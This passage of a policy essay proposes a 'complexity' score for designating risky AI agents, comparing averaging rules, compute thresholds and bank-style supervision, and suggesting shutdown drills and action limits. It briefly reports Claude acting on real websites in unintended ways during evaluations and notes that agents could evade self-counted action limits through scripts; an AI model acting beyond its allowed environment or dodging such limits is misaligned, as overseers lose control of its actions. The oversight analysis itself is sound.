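Whether a threshold should be fixed or moving depends on the indicator. Sixty million irreversible actions do the same damage whether or not another model takes more, so a threshold on actions should stay fixed, and if many models cross it, many models need supervision. A threshold on capability has to move if its purpose is to find the strongest models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests taking it from a reference model and revising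 it every six months. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, the longest time horizon would still grow to about three times that threshold before each revision.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the highest value

The laboratory model ranked highest in the first year although it could not change anything outside its sealed environment. An average allows this because a high value on one measure can make up for a zero on another. That is reasonable for banks, because a bank with many Level 3 assets and no derivatives is still hard to wind down. It is less reasonable for agents, which do damage only when all three conditions hold: they take a wrong action, they can affect something important, and nobody can stop them.

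The table applies four rules to the first-year figures. The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three shares. Under the tier rule, a model with less than 10% of irreversible actions goes into the lowest tier. Other models go into the middle tier, or into the highest if they have at least 20% on both remaining measures.

| Rule | Laboratory | Office | Shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
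| Average | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 31 | 22 |
| Highest single share | 70 | 60 | 40 |
| Tiers based on access | Lowest | Highest | Middle |

Multiplying gives the most sensible ranking here, but it depends heavily on each measurement being accurate. The laboratory model's zero is correct only if the environment is sealed, and Anthropic found Claude acting on real websites during evaluations in ways the company had not intended. Multiplying also rewards developers for reducing whichever measure is easiest to reduce. If the office model's customers add perfunctory approval clicks that halve its unattended hours, its geometric mean falls by about a fifth and its average by about a tenth, assuming the sample totals stay the same.

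Toh and Jain rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and assign the highest tier that any of these indicates. This rule is hard to game, because a developer cannot lower a powerful system's tier by declaring that it is for education. But it also ranks the laboratory model first. That fits poorly with their argument that autonomy "multiplies the consequence" of a malfunction, because a consequence that is close to zero stays small even when multiplied.

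Taking the highest value also catches more models with each measure a regulator adds. If 20% of models fail each of three unrelated tests, 49% fail at least one and fewer than 1% fail all three. The rule is therefore best suited to dangers so serious that missing one model would be worse than supervising many harmless ones.

The choice of average barely mattered in tests on real models. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, scored 15 language models on several mental abilities, such as logical reasoning, to decide which count as general-purpose. They combined the scores using the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores most. OpenAI's o1 scored 5.33, 5.26 and 5.19 respectively. With any of the three, eight models pass a cut-off of 3.5, four pass 4.0 and only o1 passes 4.5, so the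 outcome depends on the cut-off.

That finding depends on the models being about equally good at everything, so it does not carry over to complexity, where a model can have 70% of the unattended hours and none of the irreversible actions. Tiers based on access suit such uneven profiles best because they leave each figure visible and don't require a regulator to decide how many unattended hours count as much as one irreversible action. However, they create sharp boundaries and depend on tests of effective access.

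### What the measures would add to training compute

Measures based on test scores, such as the time horizon, probably add little information beyond compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which three statistical components explained 97% of the differences between models' benchmark results, and these components rose steadily with the logarithm of compute.

Compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, however. Burden and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 3.73, while a model with about 7 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on answers from its larger R1 model scored 3.68. They designed the scale so that a tenth as many people could solve tasks one level higher, so the difference is negligible. The Llama model's training compute is above the EU threshold, and models the size of the DeepSeek one normally need a small fraction of that compute.

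Access and granted autonomy add information that compute doesn't provide, at least within a single model. The retailer's research and operations agents could run on the same model, with the same training compute, but only one could empty the bank account. Comparing different models is harder because stronger models attract more customers, who produce more irreversible actions. The total number of these actions may then track reach, which Annex XIII already covers through the number of users. Dividing by users would remove that overlap, but the result would no longer show how much damage the model could do overall. A regulator could calculate the total and the per-user figure from the same data and check how closely each follows compute before giving either a weight.

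### Four ways to use complexity

Supporters of a compute threshold alone can point out that a developer knows the figure before training starts, while the tools and permissions customers give the model become known only after release. Outsiders can also check the figure roughly by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Osogami, who wants to regulate mainly by autonomy, still calls compute one of the most reliable measures, because most language models share the same basic design and differ mainly in size and training data.

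This is close to the EU's practice so far. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which cites an internal note, the Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026 and gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority. The threshold can miss a small model trained on a larger model's answers. Toh and Jain therefore propose that compute should only be able to raise a model's tier, so that a low figure never clears a model by itself.

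A score with several indicators would catch some models that compute alone misses, and a developer would have to lower several figures at once to avoid designation. Testing need not take much work if regulators start with simple tests. In the scheme of Hobbhahn and colleagues, a model that scores below 65% on a broad multiple-choice exam needs no further testing. Regulators could likewise begin a complexity score by asking whether any customer's agent can move large sums or operate industrial equipment. But the combined score would need weights, and the invented example shows how much the result depends on the formula when models score high on some indicators and low on others.

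The Basel Committee has a third use for such figures. Besides the thirteen indicators, it collects ancillary indicators, which do not enter the score but can support a supervisor's case for changing it. The Committee first calculates all scores and buckets mechanically. Authorities then propose adjustments, but only where these would materially change the bank's treatment. An AI regulator could likewise keep the compute threshold and consult the complexity figures when a model below the threshold looks dangerous. European law leaves room for this. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk, which answers questions about the law, says that a model's autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in designating it.

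Using AI indicators as ancillary evidence suits the present state of measurement well. Officials can use a figure to spot a possible problem even if it isn't comparable across developers, and developers would find it harder to game without a published formula converting it into points. But officials may collect the figures and never act on them. The Basel Committee expects adjustments to be rare, and the Commission appears never to have designated a model under Annex XIII. Requiring officials to publish a reasoned decision whenever a figure passes a set level would reduce this risk without making designation automatic.

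The last position would put the obligations on the company instead of the model. Bank supervisors already score whole groups, which prevents a bank from escaping designation by splitting itself into subsidiaries. If the office model's developer released it as two versions with half the customers each, each version would score 17.5, below the cut-off of 30, but the company would still score 35. A company-wide rule would also cover unreleased models that a developer uses internally, and it would bind the organization that has the people, money and records needed to manage a risk.

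The EU's Code of Practice already contains duties of this kind, but only for developers of designated models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Hacker and colleagues go further and list company size among the thresholds a legislator could use to decide who has obligations. They would keep this decision separate from identifying which models pose systemic risk, because it serves practical purposes such as sparing small firms.

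Designation based on company size alone would miss small developers with dangerous specialised models and the businesses that connect the tools, and it would achieve little once a developer has published a model's weights. A company-wide total of irreversible actions would measure complexity better than size, because it rises with what the developer's models do.

### Obligations that fit a complexity score

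A designated bank has to hold more capital, which makes its failure less likely. Complexity in an AI model mainly makes a failure harder to contain and repair, so the obligations on a designated developer should improve its ability to do both. A high score would be a poor reason to demand more tests of a model's knowledge of biological weapons, for example, because that danger depends on capability.

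Each measure points to a different obligation:

| High measure | Obligation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unattended hours | Agents stop at a preset limit until a person has reviewed their work | Logs of agents stopping at the limit |
| Irreversible actions | Tested plans for shutdown and rollback | Timed drills, including repairs |
| Grade 0 actions | Independent audits of the areas concerned | Results on flaws that the auditors planted |

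For the first obligation, Osogami suggests that developers or deployers submit a list of the actions an agent may take, the longest sequence it may take before a person steps in, and evidence that shorter sequences were safe. The agent would count its own actions and shut down at the limit. Because scripts make the count easy to evade, the limit should also cover running time or money spent.

A shutdown drill measures something that no bank indicator captures, because the result is a time. The damage done before the agents stop depends on that time:

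**irreversible actions before the stop = actions per minute × minutes needed to stop**

The office model takes 30 million irreversible actions a month, or about 700 a minute. If its developer needs 40 minutes to stop every agent, a fault that affects all of them can lead to about 28,000 irreversible actions before they stop. A regulator that tolerates 10,000 would give this developer 14 minutes to stop its agents and the shopping model's developer 22. If the office model's activity doubled, its limit would drop to seven minutes. A limit set this way tightens as a model's activity grows, needs no sample total, and gives developers no threshold to stay just below.

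Stopping a model quickly can itself cause harm. An agent halted halfway through a batch of payments leaves some suppliers unpaid, and an insurer that loses its claims agent builds up a backlog. The drill should therefore continue until a few large customers have restored their records from backups and moved their work to staff or a second model. This would show directly how hard the model is to withdraw, which can only be inferred from the indicators. American supervisors got more useful information from banks' resolution plans in much the same way.

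As Toh and Jain point out, these obligations assume that the developer hosts the model and can therefore limit its use, revoke access, install fixes or retire it. For a model with public weights, the regulator could only require the audits and the evidence on shorter sequences before release, and ask the largest companies that deploy it to run the shutdown drills.

A developer that fails a drill could face a restriction like those on banks with deficient resolution plans. A proportionate restriction would bar the developer from connecting new customers' agents to payment systems or industrial equipment until it passes a second drill.
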